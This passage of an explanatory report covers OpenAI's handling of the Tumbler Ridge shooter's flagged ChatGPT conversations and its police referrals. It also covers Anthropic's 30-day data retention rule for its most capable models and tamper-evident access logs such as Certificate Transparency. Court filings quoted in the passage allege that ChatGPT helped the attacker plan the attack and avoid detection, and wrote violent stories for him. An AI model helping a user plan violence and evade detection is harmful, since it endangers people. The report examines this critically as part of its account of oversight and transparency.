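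O'Leary dated the work on these criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the attack. If the new criteria were in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. In March, Solomon asked for something similar. He wanted the company to reassess whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Such a search might find another missed case, but it would also require staff to reread a year of flagged conversations, most of them probably harmless.

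Solomon said Altman had agreed to the actions he requested, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*. By 10 April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, Solomon said in Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). This let a public body see rules that users cannot. Altman also apologised to the town for not alerting the police, which British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

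### The chats become public

On 2 September 2026, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school during the attack sued OpenAI in federal court in California. They accuse the company of making a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, seeking damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

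*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that California judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the chats released, against OpenAI's wishes. She ruled on 3 December that the company had not shown specific, compelling reasons to keep them sealed. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that she allowed redactions for tactical advice, weapons instructions and some identifying details, and rejected an argument based on the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law. Confidentiality protects users, but here it had also prevented outsiders from judging OpenAI's decision against the conversations that prompted it.

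By 8 December journalists were reporting on filings that quoted the chats. According to the filings described in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026), OpenAI had failed to alert the authorities despite internal warnings.

OpenAI had asked the court the day before to dismiss the cases, and accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

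Those refusals support OpenAI's argument that the model often behaved as intended, but they also help the plaintiffs. A count of refusals is metadata, so software could have flagged such a high number without anyone reading the conversations. How useful that flag would have been depends on when the refusals occurred and how they were spread over the two accounts.

### Was the threshold too high?

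Solomon argues that AI companies should escalate credible warning signs of violence "in a timely and responsible way". The facts partly support him. OpenAI thought the account dangerous enough to ban, and its staff thought it serious enough to argue about. Requiring imminence also suited this case poorly, because the attack came eight months later. A company that waits for imminent planning will miss people who plan slowly, particularly if it bans them early and can no longer monitor them.

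OpenAI has said it would now report the account, but it made this judgment knowing what the user went on to do, so the statement is weaker evidence against the old threshold than it seems. A fair test would have reviewers apply the new criteria to a large set of old flags without knowing the outcomes, and count how many other people they would have reported.

Many of those people would be harmless. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Van Rootselaar (Global News, *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026), but many other people ask for violent stories too. Attackers are rare, like the malicious sessions in the earlier example, so even a good filter will flag far more innocent users than attackers. Armed police may then question an innocent user about a short story. Other users may stop telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts, including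 some it would have steered towards help. The law professor Geist argues that the better response to the case is to make companies more open about what they do (*More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026).

An arrest in Brazil illustrates both concerns. OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. They held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) recounts the case from a news report that OpenAI cited as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots.

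The referral may have saved a child's life. But the man denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked context that OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to consider, and that might have shown whether he was making plans or playing out a fiction.

A little algebra helps to locate the disagreement. Let p be the chance that a flagged user will attack, and r the chance that a police report would prevent it. Let B be the harm of an attack and C the harm that a needless report does to an innocent person. Reporting does more good than harm when

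p × r × B > (1 − p) × C

which means that the provider should report once p exceeds C / (C + rB). Someone who considers an attack 1,000 times as bad as a needless report, and thinks the police would prevent half the attacks they hear about, should report at a probability of about 0.2%. At that threshold roughly 500 innocent people face a report for each real attacker. Someone who puts the ratio at 100 and expects the police to prevent one attack in ten should wait until the probability reaches about 9%, or ten innocent people for each attacker.

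Two reasonable people can read the same chat, agree on how dangerous the user is and still disagree about calling the police. They may value privacy differently, or expect different things of the police, who can do little about a vague threat with no date. Reviewers also cannot estimate p to within a fraction of a percent from a conversation. If a provider lowers its threshold, the extra reports should be less accurate than the existing ones, because it was already reporting the clearest cases.

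### More than 200 referrals, and little to compare them with

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. It did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to or how many concerned threats against particular people. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria increased the number. The Brazilian case cannot be among the 200 if the man's 54 days in custody ended with his release, because his custody would have begun around 20 June, before the quarter started.

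The accuracy of the referrals matters more than their number. OpenAI sent the police about 20 innocent people's conversations in the quarter if its reviewers were right nine times in ten, and about 180 if they were right one time in ten. It published nothing that would show which figure is closer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October announcement also omitted how many accounts it had banned or paused.

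OpenAI does publish some related counts. The table combines its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 with the more recent totals in its *Trust & transparency*.

| What OpenAI counts | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government requests for user data other than content | 224 | 620 |
| Government requests for content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency government requests | 10 | 28 |
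| OpenAI's own referrals of violent threats | No figure | No figure |

The first three rows cover cases where an agency approached OpenAI. They show that officials are asking for more data and that OpenAI does not always supply it. In late 2025, it disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests. These rows do not measure how often OpenAI's reviewers contact the police unprompted. Neither publication gives the number of conversations flagged for violence, the number that staff read or the share of flags that proved wrong.

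Child-safety reporting, which the law requires, is much easier to follow. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day.

OpenAI has promised to publish a report on community safety every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, bans or the number of chats it ends automatically. The most useful addition would be an error rate, based on what the police found when they followed up.

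### Who decides, and who must act

Human review adds judgment to a flag only if the provider has defined what reviewers are looking for, who the reviewers are and what must happen when they find it. OpenAI has published its threshold for calling the police, "imminent and credible risk", but not the structured criteria behind it. Flexible criteria let staff respond to a threat that names no target, but they also make it hard to show that the company broke its own rule.

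OpenAI defines the reviewers less clearly. It says that they are trained and that experts help with difficult cases, but its April account omits how many there are, what qualifications they need and who can overrule them. The last omission matters most if British Columbia's allegation is true, because the reviewers would then have done their job and executives would have overruled them without a published rule to follow.

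In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI relies on the lack of any clear legal duty to report threats, which de Mello Barreto had also noted. It denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, OpenAI's reviewers have only a stranger's text, though they may have months of it.

OpenAI's current policy goes further than the duty the company denies having, since it allows staff to refer a user to the police even when the user has named no target. But the company wrote that policy and can change it. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, the company can still call the police about the next such account, and its executives will still be free to overrule staff who want to do so.

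## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological weapons work. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, went only to approved partners. For both versions, Anthropic required every prompt and response to be kept for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts promised zero data retention (ZDR). The rule applied to everyone who wanted the model, unlike OpenAI's Safety Retention, which applies only to customers OpenAI has reason to investigate.

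### Who had to give up zero retention

The rule changed nothing for consumers or businesses on standard terms, because Anthropic already retained their chats. It affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements that bought from Anthropic directly, used its programming tool Claude Code, or reached Claude through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, states that the requirement overrode its clients' existing ZDR agreements, with no opt-out. They could keep ZDR only by staying on older models.

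Anthropic calls the models under this rule Covered Models. It applies the label when a model is a substantial step up in capability and would be more dangerous if misused.

ZDR customers had to turn retention on themselves. On Anthropic's platform, retention is set separately for each workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account, and Anthropic does not offer ZDR in any workspace that has access to a Covered Model. A law firm that wants Fable for some matters and an older model under ZDR for the rest needs two workspaces, and has to make sure its staff use the right one. On Microsoft Foundry, it needs a second subscription.

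Some companies could become subject to the rule without choosing to. Forrester warns that any software supplier could switch its product to Fable overnight, before its clients had assessed the model or its terms.

Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June to comply with a US export-control directive. It restored Fable on 1 July with the retention rule unchanged, according to *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026). Under that rule, prompts from the first three days would have stayed in storage throughout the shutdown.

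### Why Anthropic wanted the data

Anthropic's main reason for the rule is that some attacks can be seen only across many requests. Its examples include an attack that tries hundreds of wordings, as well as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, in which each step can look like ordinary technical work.

Anthropic gave a second reason for the rule in a risk report published on 14 August. Thieves sometimes use a stolen account or API key to attack the customer it belongs to. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. The blogger finds this the better-grounded argument, since companies keep ordinary security logs for the same purpose. It also gives customers their own reason to want retention.

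Anthropic also wanted to store conversations so it could find and correct its safeguards' mistakes. At launch, Fable's safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the requests affected were harmless.

Anthropic predicted in its risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero ...", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It said this threatened its commercial success, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules, but called retention essential. Five days after the report came out, OpenAI said it expected to offer its most advanced models to businesses without retaining their data.

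Anthropic probably believes in its reasons for the rule, since it accepts such a drawback. But neither that belief nor its published cases show how much more misuse a 30-day record catches than a seven-day one. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes malicious cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026, all of which used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found none on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic credits the safeguards on Fable and Mythos with making them much less useful to attackers, but the two models had been available for only about nine weeks of the nine months.

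An incident in the risk report is a better argument for keeping data. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological misuse were off for traffic from outside contractors who rate the models' answers. This affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to Rud.is. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of their flags, so when Anthropic discovered the gap, it could check for misuse only by running a new classifier over the transcripts it still had. The new classifier flagged 62 transcripts, excluding those from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

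### What customers can check

By default, automated systems assess all retained data for harmful content. Customers have to trust Anthropic about what these systems look for and whether they run on all the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has disclosed its specific criteria for classifying something as a cyberattack or as unsafe.

The default bar on staff reading retained conversations is a limit on permissions, and customers can't see who is able to change those permissions.

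Reviewers can reach the content only through a controlled access path. Anthropic gives a flag for potential harm as an example of a reason for access, so there may be other reasons. Because the help page does not list any others, a customer cannot use it to judge whether a particular review was within the rules.

Only a "small set of approved reviewers" may use the path. Anthropic does not say how many there are or how they are trained. Keeping the group small makes leaks less likely and easier to trace, but at a company of Anthropic's size the reviewers must rely on software to choose most of what they read.

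Anthropic says it records every access in a "tamper-proof" log that reviewers "cannot suppress or modify". That restricts the people reading the content, but it doesn't establish whether the engineers who run the logging system could change an entry, or whether anyone outside Anthropic could detect the change. Some logs are built to allow outside detection. Logs can also fail in simpler ways than tampering. In the contractor incident, one setting had stopped the system from recording flags.

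The system automatically deletes the data after 30 days, so no employee has to remember to do it. Customers have to trust that the deletion happened, as they do with OpenAI's logs.

The last two controls give customers something they can examine themselves, but Anthropic offers them only to "eligible organizations". An access transparency log lets a customer see when someone opened its data. A customer that knows of a particular review, perhaps because it asked for one, can check whether the log records it. A missing entry would reveal a fault, but finding the entry would not prove that the log is complete.

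Customers who hold their own encryption key can withdraw it, but they would learn little from a record of its use. Anthropic's software needs the key for every scan, so the record would probably show regular activity but not whether a program or a person read the data.

### Three versions of the help page

Anthropic has changed the help page where it makes most of these promises. A post by lebovic on the forum Hacker News, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, includes a copy of the first version. The copy is marked "Updated in the last 15 minutes" and has the original title, which referred to "Mythos-class models" instead of Covered Models. The version with the ban on exporting data therefore came first, and Anthropic had dropped the ban by July.

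| | 9 June 2026 | July 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff may read content | After a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled access path, for example after a flag for potential harm | Same as July |
| Review tools | Prevent export, copying and downloading | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| What Anthropic keeps beyond 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or that the law requires it to keep | Data its automated systems flagged, or that the law requires it to keep | Same as July |
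| White paper on retained data | Mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned |

Anthropic may still use tools that block copying, but customers can no longer point to a public statement that it does. Such tools matter because a dishonest reviewer who can download files could take thousands of conversations, while one who can only view them on a screen might photograph a few pages.

The July text is also looser about when staff may look, giving an example where the June text named two conditions. Its change from "employees" to "personnel" may favour customers, since "personnel" would normally include contractors and "employees" might not.

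Within a day of the launch, users commenting on lebovic's post had noticed the changing language. One quoted Anthropic's announcement, which promised deletion after 30 days "in almost all cases", and another replied that the help page seemed to have changed since. A third pointed out that neither the announcement nor the help page was the contract customers sign. A business that cares about the export ban would need it written into that contract.

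The white paper covers the risks to retained data and the controls meant to reduce them. According to Forrester, it also sets out how Anthropic uses the data and when Anthropic keeps it for longer than 30 days. Anthropic published the paper in its Trust Center, a site for security documents. The paper is the fullest account of the rule, but new customers are less likely to find it now that the help page no longer mentions it.

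### When 30 days means longer

Anthropic's help page says the company retains data for 30 days, which sounds like a limit, but its list of Covered Models says "at least 30 days", which is a minimum.

The larger exception is for flagged content. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic can keep an interaction for up to two years if a classifier flags it as a possible violation of the usage policy. Under the June wording, the exception applied to data in a safety investigation, which suggests that someone had to decide to open one. Since July, a flag has been enough, so Anthropic can also keep interactions that were flagged by mistake.

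If a company ran 100,000 sessions a day with no misuse, Anthropic would hold about 3 million of them at any time under the ordinary 30-day rule. If Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged one session in a thousand and Anthropic kept each for the full two years, it would eventually hold about 73,000 flagged sessions. These are a small share of the total, but they are the most likely to contain something sensitive, such as a security team's notes on weaknesses in its own network.

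The size of the two-year store depends heavily on what counts as a flag. Fable's real-time safeguards intervened in up to 5% of sessions at launch. Anthropic does not say on its help page that each intervention triggers longer storage. If each one did, and the rate stayed at 5%, the two-year store would reach about 3.65 million sessions, more than the 30-day store.

Legal duties can also extend retention. The 2025 preservation order did not apply to OpenAI's ZDR customers, and a company that gives up ZDR to use Fable loses that protection for everything it sends to the model.

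### Who reads the data on Amazon's cloud

Before June, companies that used Claude through Bedrock had an assurance that their prompts stayed inside Amazon Web Services (AWS) and that Anthropic never saw them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) says this assurance had helped Bedrock pass many companies' legal and security reviews.

At launch, AWS required customers to opt into data sharing before they could use Fable, and warned that their data would leave AWS's security boundary. Anthropic said on its support page that data retained through Bedrock stayed in AWS. Chris Farris of Securosis, a security research firm, noted that both statements could be true if Amazon's servers held the data and Anthropic's reviewers read it there. But neither company had said so in writing, and a customer's lawyers need to know who can read the data as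 well as where it is.

Farris also objected to how AWS introduced the setting. Anyone with a suitable key could turn on sharing for a whole account with a single command. AWS did not publish a way to block this until after the launch. It also recorded the change in a separate log source that many companies' monitoring tools did not cover.

AWS has since taken over human review. When it launched Fable 5.1 in September, AWS said that Amazon personnel would do this work within AWS's own boundary. By late November, AWS's *Data retention* stated that Bedrock did not share customers' content with model makers and that the old sharing setting no longer enabled such sharing.

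This restores much of the original assurance, since customers already trust Amazon with the data. But strangers can still read it, and customers have to take Amazon's word, rather than Anthropic's, on who the reviewers are and how their access is logged. AWS is also inconsistent about how much the reviewers may read. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that classifiers flag, while the retention page says AWS may review any request to Fable. Both say AWS keeps the data for "up to" 30 days, whereas Anthropic's policy for Bedrock says at least 30.

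AWS keeps only flagged traffic for OpenAI's proprietary models on the same service. If a classifier flags one request in a thousand, AWS must store a thousand times as much traffic under Anthropic's rule.

Bedrock customers can forbid retention across their whole organisation, and AWS then rejects any request to Fable with an error. A company can test this in minutes and be fairly confident that no team is using the model by accident. Once the company allows retention, it can see the setting but not what AWS stores or who reads it.

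### The objections, and what Anthropic could answer

Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention terms. Free Press Journal, citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft was selling the model to customers at the same time through GitHub Copilot and Foundry. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, the company worried about staff sharing confidential information with the model. Selling the model while restricting it internally is consistent, since each customer can decide what to risk. Still, if Microsoft, with its legal resources and close knowledge of the product, could not approve it at once, a hospital or a small bank would have struggled to do so.

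The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the retention rule would have exposed its private questions, and the tests lose their value if the questions leak. The rule therefore hindered independent measurement of a model that Anthropic considered unusually capable.

US law requires healthcare companies to have a business associate agreement with a supplier before sharing patient data with it. Many had one with AWS, but a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ asked whether Anthropic would now have to sign one too. Amazon has since taken over the reviewing, which should ease this legal problem on Bedrock. For direct customers, Anthropic now lists which configurations its own agreements cover.

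Europeans raised a related question about data protection law. Farris treats Anthropic as a "sub-processor", a company that handles data on a customer's behalf, which would already mean amending contracts and records. A commenter on Hacker News went further, arguing that Anthropic becomes a "controller", with its own duties to the people whose details appear in the prompts. This is one reader's interpretation, and the accounts of the dispute mention no court that has adopted it, but it has some force because Anthropic decides to keep the data and uses it for its own safety work. Farris also warned that US authorities could demand the data under the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad.

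The first help page quoted the security chiefs of two large customers, the data company Databricks and the payments firm Stripe, who praised the safeguards and Anthropic's openness about retention. Anthropic chose these quotations and had removed them by July, so they are weak evidence of what customers in general thought.

Anthropic replied that it would not train new models on the data or use it for anything except safety, and that it would log all human access. It also left ZDR in place for older models. The promise about training addresses a common fear that a company's secrets might reappear in a later model's answers, but it doesn't help a lawyer or bank whose obligations forbid anyone else from holding a copy, however well protected. Those customers needed Anthropic to store the data somewhere else or not at all.

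Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic announced an alternative that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud, and offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention until it was ready. The rule stayed in force for everyone else, so the headline of CX Today's report on the change, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, is overstated.

### The default in late November 2026

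By 24 November the list of Covered Models had grown to six, with versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The default on every platform was still to retain data for at least 30 days, with automated review and the same exceptions for safety investigations and legal duties. The temporary ZDR offer covered only eligible customers' use of Fable in internal business applications. On Bedrock it was due to end on 31 December.

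A company without that offer could still use an older model under ZDR. If it sent a prompt to Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's own platform on 24 November, it could expect Anthropic to delete the prompt on 24 December at the earliest, provided no classifier had flagged the prompt and no law required Anthropic to keep it.

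## Access logs that show tampering: Certificate Transparency and Google's Access Transparency

Anthropic calls its record of staff access "tamper-proof", but anyone with enough control over a computer can delete a file on it. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing deletion requires write-once media, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. Hash chains and Merkle trees can only make a deletion detectable.

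Web browsers have relied on tamper-evident logs for years to expose wrongly issued website certificates. Google gives its cloud customers a record of when its staff open their data, but that record works differently.

### A chain of four records

Suppose a provider's reviewers open a bank's retained conversations four times in one day. For each access, the logging software computes a hash from the new record and the hash before it:

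h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

H is the hash function, and || joins the two pieces end to end. Each value therefore depends on every record up to that point.

A toy version of H, simple enough to check by hand, appends each record's two-digit code to the previous three-digit value, divides the result by 997 and keeps the remainder. If the chain starts at 100 and the first record's code is 17, the joined number is 10017, which leaves a remainder of 47, written 047. The second record's code is 52, so the next number is 04752, which leaves 764.

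| Access record | Code | Original value | Recalculated without record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reviewer A, 09:10, flagged request | 17 | 047 | 047 |
| 2. Reviewer B, 11:32, no open case | 52 | 764 | (deleted) |
| 3. Reviewer A, 14:05, flagged request | 21 | 649 | 733 |
| 4. Reviewer C, 16:40, customer's request | 64 | 159 | 583 |

Suppose someone deletes record 2 and leaves the rest of the log unchanged. A checker going from record 1 to record 3 computes H(04721) = 733, but the log has 649 beside record 3, so the mismatch appears where the record is missing.

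An operator can avoid this by recalculating everything after the gap. The shortened log then runs 047, 733, 583 and passes every internal check. The deletion can be detected only if the bank, or someone else the operator can't influence, kept the original last value, 159. Removing record 4 is easier, because the first three values remain valid without any recalculation.

The toy function has only 997 possible results, so a forger could quickly find a harmless-looking substitute for record 2 that leaves the later values unchanged. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has a 256-bit output, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute for it.

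### Keys that the machine forgets

Schneier and Kelsey add a secret key that changes after every record. The machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for the latest chain value, hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old key. Reversing the hash is infeasible, so an intruder who takes over after record 100 learns the key for record 101 but none of the earlier ones. The intruder can delete old records but can't forge convincing replacements. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key, so it can compute all the others and check the log.

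This works well to protect existing records against a hacker or dishonest employee who later gains control of the log. It helps less if customers doubt the provider itself, because a provider that also runs the trusted machine has the first key and can rebuild the whole log. Records written after a takeover have no protection, because the intruder can make the machine log anything. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines also store one another's chain values, so that a forger would have to corrupt several logs at once.

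### Short proofs from a tree

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the party writing the log may be dishonest from the start. That party has to prove its good behaviour to outside auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Hash chains make these proofs large, because auditors have to work through every record between the points they are checking. In a log of 80 million events, proving that it contained one randomly chosen event could take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, whereas the paper's design needed 3 kilobytes.

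The saving comes from a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of records in pairs. If the four access records have hashes a, b, c and d, the software hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get abcd, the root of the tree, which changes if any record changes.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator gives the bank d and ab. The bank computes c from the record itself, combines c with d, combines ab with the result, and checks that the answer matches the root it already holds. The hashes the operator provides are called an inclusion proof. The proof grows by about one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, since 2^20 is about a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes.

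Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out exact rules for building such a tree. The hash of a single record is H(0 || record) and the hash of a pair is H(1 || left || right). The leading 0 or 1 stops a forger from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. For n records, the tree splits at k, the largest power of two smaller than n:

root(n records) = H(1 || root(first k) || root(remaining n − k))

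Seven records therefore split into four and three. Suppose reviewers open the bank's data three more times the next day, adding records with the hashes e, f and g. The operator can prove that it only added to the log by sending one value, efg. The bank kept abcd overnight, so it combines abcd with efg and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had removed record 2, it could not find a value that made the result match the root. This is called a consistency proof, and for a million records it contains at most 21 hashes.

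A customer should see only its own records, but it also needs a way to know that it has all of them. Crosby and Wallach label records and carry the labels up the tree, so that each branch shows whether it contains a given label. A provider could label every access with the customer's name and prove to each customer that its list is complete, without revealing other customers' records. The same method lets an operator delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. Both uses depend on someone labelling each record correctly when it enters the log.

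Their 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or about 150 million a day. People review customer content far less often than that, so logging every review this way would take little computing power.

### Split views, rollbacks and witnesses

An inclusion proof shows that a record belongs under a particular root, but different readers may hold different roots. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that exploit this.

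In a split view, the operator shows different readers conflicting histories. It could show an auditor all four accesses and the bank a version without record 2, and both would receive valid proofs indefinitely. In a rollback, the operator shows an older version of the log. If the bank asks at 17:00, it might receive the log as it stood at 14:05, which is genuine but omits the access at 16:40.

A bank that had already seen the later root would catch the rollback, because the operator couldn't prove that the older log extends it. To expose the split view, the bank and the auditor have to compare the roots they received. If the operator signed both roots but can't prove that one log extends the other, the signed roots are evidence of the split view that the operator can't deny.

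Witnesses make such comparisons routine. A witness is an independent organisation that keeps the last root it saw and asks for a consistency proof whenever the operator publishes a new one. It signs and dates the new root only if the proof holds. Customers then reject any root that is too old or has too few signatures. If there are n witnesses and customers require q signatures, at least 2q − n witnesses must sign both of two conflicting roots for customers to accept both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the operator would need at least three dishonest or compromised witnesses.

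The witnesses see only hashes and the size of the log, so they can learn how many accesses took place but not whose data was accessed. Inclusion proofs can reveal slightly more to customers, because they may contain the hash of another customer's record. A customer who guessed the exact wording of that record could confirm the guess by hashing it. A designer can prevent this by adding a random number to every record.

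There are other ways to make sure that everyone sees the same log. Shiina and colleagues use a TEE to keep the log out of its operator's control. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing roots somewhere public, such as a newspaper. They also note that "tamper-evidence requires auditing" and show that auditors can check a random sample of roots. If auditors check 1% of roots, an operator that tampers with 300 of them has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, provided it doesn't know in advance which roots they will check.

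### How certificate logs caught a mistake

When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that the site is entitled to use the bank's web address. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates. If an authority issues one to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the bank, and the bank may never find out.

Certificate Transparency lets a website owner, such as a bank, see which certificates have been issued for its site. Certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp that commits the log's operator to publishing the certificate within a set time. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack these timestamps. Website owners, or firms working for them, check new entries for certificates the owners didn't request.

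Laurie and colleagues say that the logs don't prevent certificates from being wrongly issued and can't detect them without help. A bad certificate can also be in use for up to twice the promised publishing time before anyone can find it in a log, or up to two days if the promised time is 24 hours.

In September 2015 Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate it had not requested. Symantec's Thawte business had issued an advance copy of the certificate, which is what certificate authorities often submit for logging. Symantec said employees had created it during testing, and it dismissed some of them. Because the logs are open to outsiders, Google could check Symantec's account by searching them again, and it found further questionable certificates that Symantec's first report had left out.

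Google's Chrome browser had required logging for that type of certificate since the start of the year, which gave certificate authorities a strong reason to log those certificates. A certificate is useless until its holder shows it to a browser, and the browser can reject it if it isn't logged. Access logs lack this enforcement, because a reviewer who reads a bank's conversation doesn't have to show the bank anything afterwards. To get the same effect, a provider has to build a store that won't decrypt a conversation until the log has accepted a record of the access.

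Even here, the protection against split views is incomplete. Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a trusted third party and leave methods for comparing readers' views to further research. They recommend that websites present timestamps from several logs, which makes it harder for an authority and one dishonest log to collude.

### What Google tells its cloud customers

Google Cloud rents out storage and computing, and its Vertex AI platform hosts generative AI models. Google Cloud's Access Transparency service sends a customer a record when Google's staff open that customer's data. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, the service is on by default for every customer organisation.

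In a sample record from 2017, an engineer based in the United States but working from Canada reads a stored file for a support case. The record contains the time, the file's name, the case number and a reference to the customer's approval. It reaches the logging system about 13 seconds after the software writes it.

The record tells customers only the accessor's employer, country and type of job, not their name. Customers can therefore notice an access from an unexpected country, but not repeated access by the same person. The job title "Support Agent" means the accessor was an AI support agent, in which case Google gives no location.

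A record can also make an access look more intrusive than it was. The label DATA_READ means the accessor had permission to read customer data, but does not confirm that they read any. Every record carries one of five reason codes, and customers can check some of these more easily than others.

| Reason code | What it covers | What a customer could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | A support request | Its own support case |
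| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Troubleshooting that Google started | Usually nothing, since Google withholds internal ticket numbers |
| GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT | A suspected outage | Signs of an outage at that time |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | A legal demand | A notice from Google, if the law allows one |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Security, fraud, abuse or compliance | Usually nothing |

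Safety monitoring falls under the last code. Google Cloud (2025) describes such reviews as rare. In its example, software detects bitcoin mining on a customer's machine, and Google then confirms that malware is responsible and removes it. The code also covers complaints from other users and checks on whether the customer is breaking Google's terms. An innocent customer therefore can't tell from the code whether Google suspects it of anything. The code may also alert a guilty customer that someone is looking.

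Google does not record every access. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists these exceptions:

- accesses that the law forbids Google to disclose
- accesses by Google staff whom the customer has admitted through its own permission settings, which go into a separate audit log if the customer has enabled it
- queries that don't target customer data, such as one for the average size of records in a database shared by several customers
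- public identifiers and the names of resources, such as storage buckets and datasets
- accesses by Google's standard automated systems, which run code that has passed a security and privacy review

Because of the legal exception, a customer with an empty log can't tell whether nobody looked or Google isn't allowed to say. The exception for names could matter to a bank that has named a dataset after the company it plans to buy. The last exception would presumably cover a safety classifier that ran as part of Google's standard code. If so, the log would show when Google's staff reviewed a customer's prompts but not how often software had scanned them.

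Generative AI on Vertex AI is among the Google Cloud services that produce Access Transparency logs, but coverage elsewhere on the platform is uneven. For Vertex AI Search, Google Cloud's *Supported services* says that staff access "isn't always logged".

### Approval, and what the signature proves

Access Transparency informs customers of an access. With a related service called Access Approval, a Google administrator needs approval from someone at the customer before opening its data, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*. A bank could approve access for support cases and refuse all other requests, and it can revoke an active approval.

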